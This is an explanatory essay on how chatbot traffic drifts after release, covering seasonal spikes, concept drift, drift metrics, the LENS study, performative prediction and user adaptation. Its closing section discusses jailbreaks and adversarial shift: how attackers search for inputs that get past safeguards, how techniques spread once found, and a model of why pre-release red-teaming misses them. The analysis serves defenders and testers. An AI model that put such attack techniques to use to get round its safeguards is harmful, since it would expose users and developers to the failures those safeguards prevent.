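On 14 April 2026, the day before the US deadline for filing tax returns, tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. Copilot had a similar spike in conversations about relationships on Valentine's Day. These spikes follow the calendar, so a developer can prepare for them, although they look like isolated jumps in a few months of data. An earthquake or a bank failure could change the inputs just as quickly without warning.

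Product launches also cause jumps in use, and some of the increase may last. ChatGPT gained new image-generation tools in the spring of 2025, and requests for images and other media spiked in April. The spike faded, but these requests settled at a higher share of consumer messages than before, just over 7% in July 2025 compared with 2% a year earlier. On desktop computers, Copilot users' requests to create art and design ranked third and fourth for two months in 2025 and then left the top ten. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that public interest in image generation at the time may explain this. During the first weeks of such a jump, a developer can't tell from the traffic alone whether any of the extra use will last.

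### The move of coding work between products

Anthropic's March 2026 report, *Learning curves*, describes a more lasting change. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai, the company's consumer site, and rose by 14% in its API traffic. Anthropic attributes this to coding work moving to Claude Code, its coding agent, which sends requests through the API.

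The timing of the shift is less clear than its direction. These tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations in the November 2025 sample and 35% in February 2026, so if Anthropic counted them the same way both times, the decline on Claude.ai came before November. Part of the rise in the API may also come from how Anthropic counts tasks. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, and Anthropic labels each as a separate task, so a job that used to count as one conversation can now count many times.

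When work moves to another product, the form of the inputs changes too. In the June data, for conversations that produced a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt. Claude Code also ran on Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of models at the time of the March report, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% for chat and Cowork. A suite of chat prompts for the same tasks would therefore differ from Claude Code's traffic in the number of human turns and often in the model used.

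A single change in usage can combine a trend and a cycle. On Claude.ai, coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic thinks winter breaks explain some of the decline in coursework and notes that more casual users were signing up from around February, which is a composition effect. Two samples aren't enough to separate these causes. If a developer removed a third of the coursework prompts from a test suite in February to match this decline, the suite might have too few by the next exam season.

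Small public datasets can make drift look larger than it is. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that one category's share of WildChat's Australian conversations rose from 34% in January 2025 to 60% in June, and interprets the overall trend as use broadening towards conversational and personal topics. But *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excluded the part of WildChat that includes those months because it had suspicious spikes. A few heavy users or automated scripts could cause a large swing in a sample from one country.

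### When the right answer changes

Concept drift is a change in the right answer to a question, whereas in the cases above people changed what they asked. For example, the US standard deduction is an amount that taxpayers can subtract from their income before calculating federal income tax. For the 2025 tax year, the Internal Revenue Service had set it at $15,000 for a single person. On 4 July 2025 a new law raised it to $15,750 for that same year, so a chatbot that correctly answered "$15,000" in June would have been wrong if it gave the same answer in August.

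A change in a developer's policy can have the same effect. If a company decides that its chatbot should no longer estimate a user's tax bill, a careful estimate that used to pass now fails.

Concept drift causes more errors when the affected questions also become more common. Suppose tax questions normally make up 0.5% of a chatbot's traffic and it gets 2% of them wrong, which adds 0.01 percentage points to its overall failure rate. A change in the law then raises its error rate on tax questions to 10%, and the filing deadline makes those questions eight times as common, or 4% of traffic. They now add 0.4 percentage points to the overall failure rate, 40 times as much as before.

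### Training a classifier to tell old inputs from new

A developer can measure drift in the inputs without knowing the right answers, for example by training a classifier to predict when each message arrived. If the inputs have not changed, the classifier can do no better than chance.

1. Take equal numbers of messages from the two periods, such as 10,000 from November and 10,000 from February, and label each one "old" or "new".
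2. Set aside 1,000 messages from each period.
3. Train the classifier on the remaining 18,000 to predict the label from the text.
4. Measure its accuracy on the 2,000 messages it has not processed before.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With 2,000 messages, chance typically moves accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points (√(0.25/2,000)), so 54% would be strong evidence of drift.

The size of the drift limits how accurate any classifier can be. If p_i is the old share of category i and q_i its new share, and the classifier has only the categories to go on, then

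$$\text{best possible accuracy}=\frac12+\frac14\sum_i |q_i-p_i|$$

On Claude.ai, personal use rose by 7 points and coursework fell by 7, while all other use, including work, made up 46% of both samples. A classifier that uses only these categories can therefore tell new conversations from old ones with at most 0.5 + (0.07 + 0.07)/4 = 53.5% accuracy. It would do this by labeling every personal conversation "new" and every coursework conversation "old", and could guess on the rest. A classifier that used the full text could do better, because it could also detect changes within each category.

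Its output can also help a developer correct an old test score. If c is the estimated probability that a message is new, then c/(1−c) estimates that kind of message's new share divided by its old share. For coursework, c is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.19) = 0.39, and c/(1−c) is 0.12/0.19 = 0.63. This ratio is the importance weight needed for the correction.

A classifier can tell two periods apart accurately even when the system is doing equally well in both. If an app update puts the date at the top of every message, the classifier can separate the periods perfectly, though the date may make no difference to the replies. Accuracy can also be misleading if one user's messages are in both the training data and the set-aside data. Someone who sends hundreds of near-identical requests in February makes February easy to recognise, even if nobody else's requests have changed. The developer can prevent this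 by keeping each user's messages together, in either the training data or the set-aside data.

### The population stability index

Credit analysts use a simpler measure, the population stability index, to check whether current loan applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build a scoring model:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Both factors are positive if a category grows and negative if it shrinks, so every change adds to the index, and a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another. Swapping the two periods doesn't change the index.

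| Claude.ai conversations | November 2025 (p) | February 2026 (q) | q − p | ln(q/p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.182 | 0.013 |
| Coursework | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.460 | 0.032 |
| Work and anything else | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Index** | | | | | **0.045** |

Analysts conventionally treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. These thresholds would not have flagged the change in the mix of uses on Claude.ai, even though coursework's share had fallen by 37%.

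The thresholds are conventions, and the index depends on how the developer divides the traffic. If coursework and personal use were combined as "not work", the index would be zero, because their combined share was 54% both times. With finer categories, it could pass 0.1. Suppose, using invented figures, that the 46% of conversations that were for work consisted of coding, which fell from 20% to 12% of all conversations, and other work, which rose from 26% to 34%. Splitting work into these two categories would add 0.062 and bring the index to 0.107, even though the conversations were the same.

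A category that didn't exist in the old data makes the index infinite, because its old share is zero. Analysts usually replace the zero with a tiny number, but the size of that number affects the result. For a new kind of request that makes up 1% of traffic, replacing zero with 0.01% adds 0.046 to the index, while replacing it with 0.0001% adds 0.092.

Rare categories hardly affect the index. If the share of ChatGPT messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania rose tenfold from OpenAI's estimate of 0.01%, the index would increase by only 0.002. At the July 2025 volume, that rise would mean over 16 million more such messages a week. A developer who cares about a rare and dangerous kind of message has to track its count separately.

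Small samples can produce a high index by chance. When two samples of n messages come from the same distribution over k categories, the index averages about 2(k − 1)/n. With three categories and 100 messages from each period, the average is 0.04, almost as high as the figure for Claude.ai. With half a million messages from each, it is 0.000008. Anthropic's samples are large enough that the change on Claude.ai is clearly real, though it may still be unimportant.

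Ordinary cycles can also change the mix of uses more than a lasting shift does. If the personal share is 35% on weekdays and 49% at weekends, an index with only two categories, personal and everything else, comes to 0.081. The same index for Claude.ai from November to February is 0.021, so by this measure the mix among Claude's users changes about four times as much every Saturday as Claude.ai's did over those three months. A developer who compares a Friday with a Saturday will get a high reading every week. Comparing whole weeks makes more sense, as does comparing the same month in different years once there is enough data.

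Neither the index nor the classifier measures how well the system performs, and neither would have registered the new standard deduction.

### The LENS study

To find out whether drift harms performance, Seegmiller and Preum of Dartmouth College trained models on one set of WildChat prompts and tested them on another. They describe this method, LENS, in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*.

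They used 479,000 English conversations and kept only the first message and reply of each. They divided these in three ways:

- **Time:** twelve buckets of equal size in date order, which they call months.
- **User group:** eight groups, according to how early people first appeared in WildChat and how many prompts they sent per day. The researchers treated each anonymised internet address as one user.
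- **Place:** nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

This gave Seegmiller and Preum 192 settings, each pairing training data from one pool with test prompts from another. For each setting, they fine-tuned two copies of a small model on WildChat prompts and replies. The mismatched copy was trained on the other pool, such as Tokyo's conversations for a test on California's prompts. The matched copy, which they call the oracle, was trained on other conversations from the pool that supplied the test prompts. Both copies answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They did this with three base models, for a total of 81 mismatched models and 57,600 comparisons.

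The main measure of similarity between the training and test prompts was a score called MAUVE. To calculate it, a program converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the prompts into clusters and compares how common each cluster is in the two samples. A score near 1 means the samples are alike, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap.

| Training and test prompts differ in | Settings | MAUVE similarity | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won | Tied |
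|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 72 | 0.96 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The similarity scores are good evidence that prompts differ by time, user group and place, since all three are well below the 0.96 for random samples. But the size of the difference depends on the measure. Seegmiller and Preum also calculated perplexity, which is how hard the test prompts are for the trained model to predict. By that measure, prompts from different user groups were slightly closer to each other than random samples were. Differences between places were the largest on all four of the study's main measures.

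In the abstract's phrase "large performance drops (73% average loss)", 73% is the average share of comparisons that the mismatched model lost to the matched one. It is not a drop in accuracy, since the study did not count how many answers were correct. If both models gave good answers and the judge slightly preferred the matched model's answer every time, the loss rate would be 100%.

The average also combines very different results. For drift over time, the kind a developer meets from month to month, the mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Excluding ties, the matched model won about 54% of the time, so training on older prompts was only a modest disadvantage.

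That disadvantage tended to grow as the training data got older. In one setting, a model trained on months 0 to 3 and tested on month 7 lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%. Training and test prompts also became less similar as the gap grew, which fits with drift causing the losses. But the replies in WildChat come from various OpenAI models. If the mix of those models changed over the year, a model trained on older data learned from different replies as well as different prompts.

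### Why user groups lost more with less measured drift

Models tested on a different user group's prompts lost about twice as often as models tested on prompts from a different time, even though prompts were more alike across groups (0.61) than across time (0.54). The model trained on Tokyo's prompts and tested on California's lost 77% of comparisons, although the similarity score for those prompts was 0.54, the same as the average over time. Something that the similarity score does not capture must account for the difference.

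The design of the training sets probably explains much of why losses were smaller over time than across user groups. In the tests over time, the matched model was trained on a random sample from all the months up to and including the test month. For a test on month 5, only about 1,700 of its 10,000 training prompts came from month 5 itself. The mismatched model might have been trained on months 0 to 2, which also supplied about half of the matched model's data. In the tests across user groups, all 10,000 of the matched model's prompts came from the test group and none of the mismatched model's did. This design would make losses smaller over time even if time and user group mattered equally. A fairer comparison would train the matched model on the test month alone.

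Repeated templates may also have contributed. Seegmiller and Preum read a small selection of prompts and found that people who sent many prompts often reused a template. One template asked for a very short reply to a message and told the model to return only that reply. The researchers had removed exact duplicates, but copies of a template containing different messages would have stayed in the data. A matched model could learn the required format from many examples, while a mismatched model that began with a friendly sentence would lose.

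However, templates are unlikely to be the main cause. Light users, who wrote more varied prompts, supplied the test prompts in two of the eight groups. If templates explained most of the losses, those two groups should have had much lower loss rates. But loss rates across user groups averaged 87%, with a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points. Loss rates for places were just as high, and there the researchers noted cultural and linguistic differences, not templates.

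Better training data in some groups can't explain the result either. Each group was used for both training and testing, so if one group's data had simply been better, models trained on it would have won often on other groups' prompts. Mismatched models won only 1% to 2% of comparisons, which is surprisingly low given that both models were copies of the same model trained to imitate OpenAI's chatbots. One possible reason is that the same people supplied both training and test prompts, so the matched model could have learned their habits. The researchers kept the test prompts out of the training data but do not say whether they also separated the users.

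Seegmiller and Preum measured the similarity of random samples but did not report loss rates for models trained on them, which would be a useful control. Two models trained on separate random samples of all users should win about equally often. If one lost 80% of the time, the procedure would be at fault. If they came out even, the large losses across groups and places would be more credible, though they would still come from small models trained on one group or place at a time. The study did not test a model trained on a mixture of all the groups, which is closer to what a developer with a broad user base would release.

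## How a released model changes what people ask of it

Releasing a model causes some of the changes in its live traffic. As people learn what a chatbot does well, they ask for more of that, reuse wordings that worked, hand over longer jobs and stop trying things that fail. Programmers with a better coding model, for example, may request whole applications instead of single functions. Attackers adapt too. Other changes would happen whichever model people were using, such as the jump in tax questions before the April deadline.

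To separate the two, a developer would need to know what the same people would have asked in the same weeks if the old model had stayed in place. This can't be observed directly, but a developer can estimate it by keeping a random group of users on the old model and comparing their requests with everyone else's. The distinction matters for testing because developers can find seasonal patterns and trends in records of past traffic, but not the requests that people will make only once a better model exists.

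### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of models that change their own data. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from releasing that model. The model's average loss is then

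$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where Z is a case and ℓ measures how badly the model handles it. A change in θ affects both how well the model handles each case and which cases it receives. In the failure rate formula, P would depend on the model as well as f.

Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining. In the theory, each round of retraining finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced:

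$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A stable point is a model that is already the best one for the data its own release produces, so retraining returns the same model. Whether repeated retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε:** the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters.
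- **Strong convexity, γ:** the least curvature that the loss has as the parameters change. A high value means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum.
- **Smoothness, β:** the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ.

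Suppose users bring tasks of difficulty 10 + 0.5θ, where θ is the difficulty the developer tuned the model for. The loss is the squared gap between the task difficulty and θ, so γ and β are both 2. The theorem therefore requires ε to be below 1, and here it is 0.5. Each retraining sets θ to the latest task difficulty. Starting from zero, θ goes to 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and approaches 20, where the tasks users bring match the difficulty the model is tuned for (10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20).

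If users respond more strongly, so that difficulty is 10 + 1.2θ, repeated retraining produces the sequence 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and so on without limit. The only solution of θ = 10 + 1.2θ is −50, and each retraining moves θ further from it.

| Rise in difficulty per unit of θ | θ after each of four retrainings | How far users' next tasks exceed θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63 |
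| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 |

If the difficulty of users' tasks rises by one unit for each unit the model improves, the tasks stay 10 units above the model's level. If difficulty rises by 1.2 units instead, the gap widens with each improvement.

A stable point isn't always the best model. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point. Retraining settles on a forecast of 76.7%, which matches the chance of heads exactly. But a forecast of 90% raises the chance of heads to 80%, and its average squared error is lower (0.170 compared with 0.179) because the coin has become more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes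 cases in which the stable point is arbitrarily worse than the best model. A chatbot could similarly lower its live failure rate without getting better at anything, by discouraging users from making difficult requests.

### Assumptions that chatbots break

The theory requires the data to depend only on which model is released, so that releasing the same model at two different times produces the same data. Chatbot traffic also depends on the season, on who has signed up, and on what people have learned from earlier models and competitors' products. A model released in May would therefore receive different requests if the developer released it again in December.

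Users can also respond abruptly. If a model that completes 79% of bookkeeping jobs correctly is useless to an accountant and one that completes 80% is worth paying for, a tiny improvement brings in a new kind of work. No finite ε can bound how much the data shift relative to the change in the model when there is such a jump. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the data switch between two values at a threshold, and retraining alternates between two models forever.

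Large language models are neural networks, so their loss is generally not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits chatbots better, since users respond to the replies, not to the parameters. Developers also retrain by adding new data, changing the model's size and training it for abilities that few users have requested yet, rather than by finding the exact best model for last month's traffic.

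*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that if any of the theorem's three conditions fails, retraining is not guaranteed to converge. It may still converge in practice. For chatbots, the theory is most useful as a way to ask how much requests change when the model does, which experiments can measure.

### An experiment with two image generators

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how people's wording changes with the model. In December 2023 they gave each participant a target picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by prompting an image generator. They randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt first. Participants didn't know which version they had. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was in the top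 fifth. The analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

A program scored how closely each image resembled the target, and the researchers averaged the scores of ten images per prompt because the same prompt can produce different images. People using DALL-E 3 without prompt rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than those using DALL-E 2, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably mostly description.

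To separate the better model from the better prompts, Jahani and colleagues later ran both groups' prompts on both generators.

| Prompts written by users of | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | baseline | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (could be chance) | +0.0164 |

Running the prompts of DALL-E 2's users on DALL-E 3 improved results by 0.0084, which is 51% of the total improvement. The rest came from people writing their prompts differently. A developer who tested DALL-E 3 only on the older prompts would therefore have found about half of the improvement that users got. On prompts written by DALL-E 3's users, the difference between the two models is 0.0144.

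The estimate that changed prompts account for half of the total gain is imprecise. The p-value for their effect is 0.024, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the total gain. It is more certain that changed prompts contributed to the gain, and because people were randomly assigned to models, the result can't be explained by more skilled people choosing the newer one.

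GPT-4's rewriting of prompts removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3. It often added details or changed the meaning, which made it harder for people to control the image. Rewriting might help users who want an attractive picture but have no particular one in mind.

The experiment covered one upgrade and lasted at most 25 minutes per person. It shows that people reword their requests when given a better model, but because it fixed the task, it cannot show whether they also choose harder tasks.

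### Newer and more experienced users of Claude

If people learn to use a system, those who have used it longer should get better results. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic compared users who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else, using conversations from 5 to 12 February. Claude judged from each transcript whether the conversation had succeeded.

Experienced users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, which suggests that experienced users bring more tasks that Claude tends to do well. After further adjustments for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points. Experienced users were also 8.7 points less likely to just give Claude an instruction and more likely to work through a task in several rounds, according to The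 Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

Learning is a plausible explanation, since the image experiment shows that people adapt within minutes. But if most learning happens in the first few sessions, many people in Anthropic's newer group had already done it, so learning can explain a gap at six months only if some skills take much longer to develop.

The cohorts may have differed from the start. People who signed up early may be more technical or more patient. Comparing people doing the same task only partly removes this difference, because two people can both ask for a company valuation when only one knows what a discount rate is.

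Survivorship could produce the same gap without any learning, because people who got poor results may have left. Suppose half of new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 50%, for an average of 65%. If 42% of the less successful half quit within six months, everyone else stays, and nobody improves, the average among those who remain is 69%, which matches Anthropic's 4-point gap.

Anthropic acknowledges both alternatives. It could test for survivorship by checking whether people who later quit were already less successful in their first month, and for learning by following the same people over time while adjusting for changes in the model. Until then, the 4-point difference is good evidence that experienced users get better results, but weak evidence that experience is the reason.

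Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had language models label about 27,000 WildChat conversations for the user's skill with AI, the complexity of the task and any signs of failure. After adjustments for complexity and length, greater skill went with more success. Before those adjustments, the most skilled users had the higher failure rate, with failures in 64% of their conversations compared with 24% among the least skilled. Skilled users also brought much harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale compared with 1.5.

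The skill ratings in this study are partly circular. The labelling model counted correcting and refining the AI's answers as signs of skill, but people have more reason to do that when an answer is bad, so a failure can cause a high rating. Corrections also make skilled users' failures easier to detect, whereas 86% of the least skilled users' failures left no visible sign, such as a complaint. A developer who counts complaints would overestimate how well the system serves these users.

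WildChat also contains a use that people apparently abandoned. A widely shared template for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, accounts for 4,335 of the sampled conversations, and the results often failed to match what users had specified. The template had practically disappeared by October 2024. People may have stopped using it because of the poor results or because a fad had ended.

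### Why live success can stay flat

A better model's live success rate can stay flat or fall if people bring it harder tasks. For example, the share of hard requests might double after an upgrade. The success rate can also stay flat or fall when users the model serves poorly send a larger share of the traffic.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy requests | 95% | 97% |
| Success on hard requests | 55% | 72% |
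| Success on the old mix (20% hard) | **87%** | 92% |
| Success on the new mix (40% hard) | 79% | **87%** |

The developer's two live figures, in bold, show no progress. But on the old mix of requests, the new model is 5 points better than the old one, which is how much the upgrade would have helped if people hadn't changed what they asked for. On the new mix it is 8 points better, which is how much worse the old model would have done on what people ask now. A fixed test suite built from old traffic can measure only the 5-point gain.

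The old suite is also likely to cover the hard requests least, and longer jobs can fail in ways that don't show up in a short test.

### Evidence that harder tasks follow better models

Programming offers the clearest evidence. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, worked with Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago to study developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Two much stronger models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, came out during the study. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) reports that low-complexity messages increased by 22% and high-complexity ones by 68%. Developers first did more of the same kind of work, then moved to more complex tasks after four to six weeks. That delay is consistent with people gradually discovering what a model can do, but the study had no comparison group that kept the old models, so it can't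 rule out a trend that was already under way.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a larger change among people with personal accounts on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An automatic classifier estimated how long each request would take an experienced person.

| Users who sent at least one task of | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
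| Eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

Someone who sends more requests has more chances to send a long one, so heavier use could raise both figures without any change in the mix of tasks. If all users were alike and every request had the same chance of being long, users would need to send about 2.8 times as many requests to explain the one-hour figures and 14 times as many to explain the eight-hour figures. No single increase fits both, so the mix probably shifted towards longer tasks. But Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June, so many of the people in the May sample were new, and some of the shift may come from them rather than from existing users changing what they ask for.

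People also let agents work for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it stops or the user interrupts. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust or better software contributed. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so tracking only typical use would have missed the change. From mid-January, the longest stretches became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled in about a month.

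People seem to trust Claude Code more as they use it. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong, although survivorship could affect these figures too.

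These studies support the claim that tasks get harder, but other evidence contradicts the idea that this keeps live success flat. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The estimated price of the work in an average session, based on freelance job postings, rose by 27%, and success rates also rose in sessions that produced code. Difficulty seems to have risen more slowly than the model's ability, though the comparison is rough because a task can be expensive to hire someone for and still easy for Claude. The rising ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied reactions in ChatGPT also suggests that ability has risen faster than difficulty.

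On Claude's consumer site, the average task became slightly simpler between November 2025 and February 2026, even though Anthropic released stronger models around that time. The schooling needed to understand a typical user's message fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes. Coding work was moving to other products and casual users were arriving, so these averages can't show whether individual users became more ambitious.

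The delay that Cursor found affects how long a live experiment should run. A developer who gives a random group the new model for one week would probably record people doing more of their usual work and miss the harder tasks that come a month later. Keeping a random group on the old model for two or three months would capture both, but those users would have a worse product during that time. The comparison could still understate the effect, because people on the old model may hear from colleagues what the new one can do and start attempting harder tasks.

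## Why new attack techniques keep appearing after release

After a model is released, some people try to make it fail by studying its responses, searching for inputs that get past its safeguards, and sending the ones that work as often as they like. An input that nobody has sent before can become common the day after someone discovers that it works. The resulting change in live traffic is called adversarial shift. It is a kind of covariate shift, because the inputs change but the correct responses to them do not. For example, a request for help with a nerve agent calls for a refusal however the user words it.

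A failure rate averages over everything users send, whereas an attacker needs only one input that works. Let c(x) be the hours it takes to find input x, and h the hours an attacker is willing to spend. The number that matters is then

$$W(h)=\max_{x\,:\,c(x)\le h} f(x)$$

which is the chance of failure on the worst input the attacker can find in that time. In the earlier example, version A failed on 20% of adversarial prompts and version B on 10%. Someone who tries such prompts at random needs five attempts on average to defeat version A and ten to defeat version B, and can then reuse whatever worked. Halving the average failure rate has cost this attacker five extra messages.

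### Spam filters and the spammer's reply

The theory began with email spam filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described how the filters worked well until spammers learned to fool them, and how each improvement then led to new tricks. It distinguished this from ordinary concept drift because spam changes in response to the filter. Data also change in response to the model in performative prediction, but spammers change their messages specifically to make the filter fail.

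Dalvi and colleagues treated the problem as a game. The spammer gains something when an email gets through and loses something for every change to it. The spammer's best strategy is to find the changes that defeat the filter with the smallest loss, and to make them only if that loss is less than the gain. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 units for getting an email through and lost one for each change, so the spammer could make up to 20 changes per email without a net loss.

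| Filter | Emails | Spam missed, out of 481 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | As first written | 94 |
| Standard | After the spammer adapts | 481 |
| Designed to expect the spammer's changes | After the spammer adapts | 93 |

On the original emails, the standard filter caught four-fifths of the spam. Once the spammer adapted to it, it caught none.

The result for the filter that expected the changes is encouraging but depends on generous assumptions. Each side knew the other's costs exactly, and the spammer did not suspect that the filter had anticipated the changes. With a different set of permitted changes, that filter missed 164 emails, compared with 408 for the standard one. When the two sides took turns adapting, the filter's results kept alternating between two levels. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called the assumption of a perfectly informed attacker unrealistic and studied how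 an attacker learns enough about a filter to defeat it. Learning this is much easier once the filter is in public use.

Researchers were slow to build this into their tests. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett objected that studies generally treated spam as a static problem of sorting texts. Testing a filter on a fixed collection of old spam measures how well it handles tricks that spammers have already used.

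### What release changes

An attack technique for a chatbot is a reusable way to compose inputs that defeat its safeguards. Researchers call it a universal jailbreak if it works across a wide range of forbidden requests, though they use different thresholds.

Release greatly increases the number of people searching for attack techniques. If one in 100,000 of a billion users spent ten hours a year searching, they would spend 100,000 hours in total. Few of them need to be malicious, since many people try to defeat safeguards out of curiosity or for sport. Other users will find failures by accident, but an attacker can work out why a failure happened and repeat it.

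New features, such as web search, memory or file uploads, give attackers routes that earlier tests of the safeguards did not cover. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, says that letting customers fine-tune a model can introduce weaknesses that are hard to repair. The institute also found that more capable models were hardly any better at resisting attacks. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance, so developers can't expect each new model to fix the last one's weaknesses.

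The first person to discover an attack technique may need weeks, but anyone who reads about it can copy it in minutes. If a thousand people share what they find, only one of them has to discover a technique before all of them can use it.

Finding a technique that works also brings rewards. Criminals may profit from it, hobbyists gain a reputation, and developers pay people who report it. In the spam game, a larger gain makes more burdensome changes worthwhile, and it presumably makes a longer search worthwhile too. Unlike criminal profits, developers' payments reward finders for reporting the weakness to the developer, who can then repair it.

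Developers also tend to build safeguards around the attacks they already know. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) argues that when researchers optimise defences against specific attacks without fully modelling how attackers adapt, they create an arms race between papers on attack and papers on defence. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The filters were trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Of 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, many of them versions of attacks that had worked on other models, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. That is a large improvement against known attacks, but the test doesn't measure how long someone would need to find a new one.

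### A model of discovery

A simple model shows why a technique can survive careful testing and then surface soon after release. Suppose that it takes M hours of searching, on average, to find a certain technique, and that every hour has the same small chance, 1/M, of success. The chance that t hours all miss it is (1 − 1/M)^t, which is close to e^(−t/M). If testers spend t hours before release and outsiders spend u hours afterwards, the chance that the testers miss the technique and the outsiders find it is

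$$P=e^{-t/M}\left(1-e^{-u/M}\right)$$

If M is 10,000, the testers spend 3,000 hours and the outsiders spend 100,000, the probability that the testers miss the technique and the outsiders find it is e^(−0.3) × (1 − e^(−10)), or about 74%. Almost all the uncertainty is about whether the testers find it, because the outsiders are practically certain to.

| Average hours to find the technique | Testers miss it | Outsiders find it | Missed before release and found after |
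|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 100% | 74% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 63% | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Testers usually find the easy techniques, and nobody finds most of the extremely hard ones. The chance that testers miss a technique and someone finds it after release is highest between these extremes, peaking at 87% for a technique that takes about 28,000 hours to find.

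A system probably has more than one weakness. Suppose 20 attack techniques work against it, and each takes an average of 10,000 hours to find. In 3,000 hours, testers would find about five and miss 15. If outsiders then spread 100,000 hours over a year, or 274 hours a day, they would find the first of the remaining techniques after an average of 667 hours, which is about two and a half days. The developer could therefore have to announce a failure in the week of the launch, even after competent testing.

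By the same calculation, if the developer repairs each weakness as it comes to light, outsiders should find all 15 in about 33,000 hours, or four months. Each weakness would take longer to find on average than the one before, with the last taking an average of 10,000 hours. New techniques would keep appearing after that only if something created new weaknesses. New features, new models and the repairs themselves could all do so.

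### Where the model's assumptions fail

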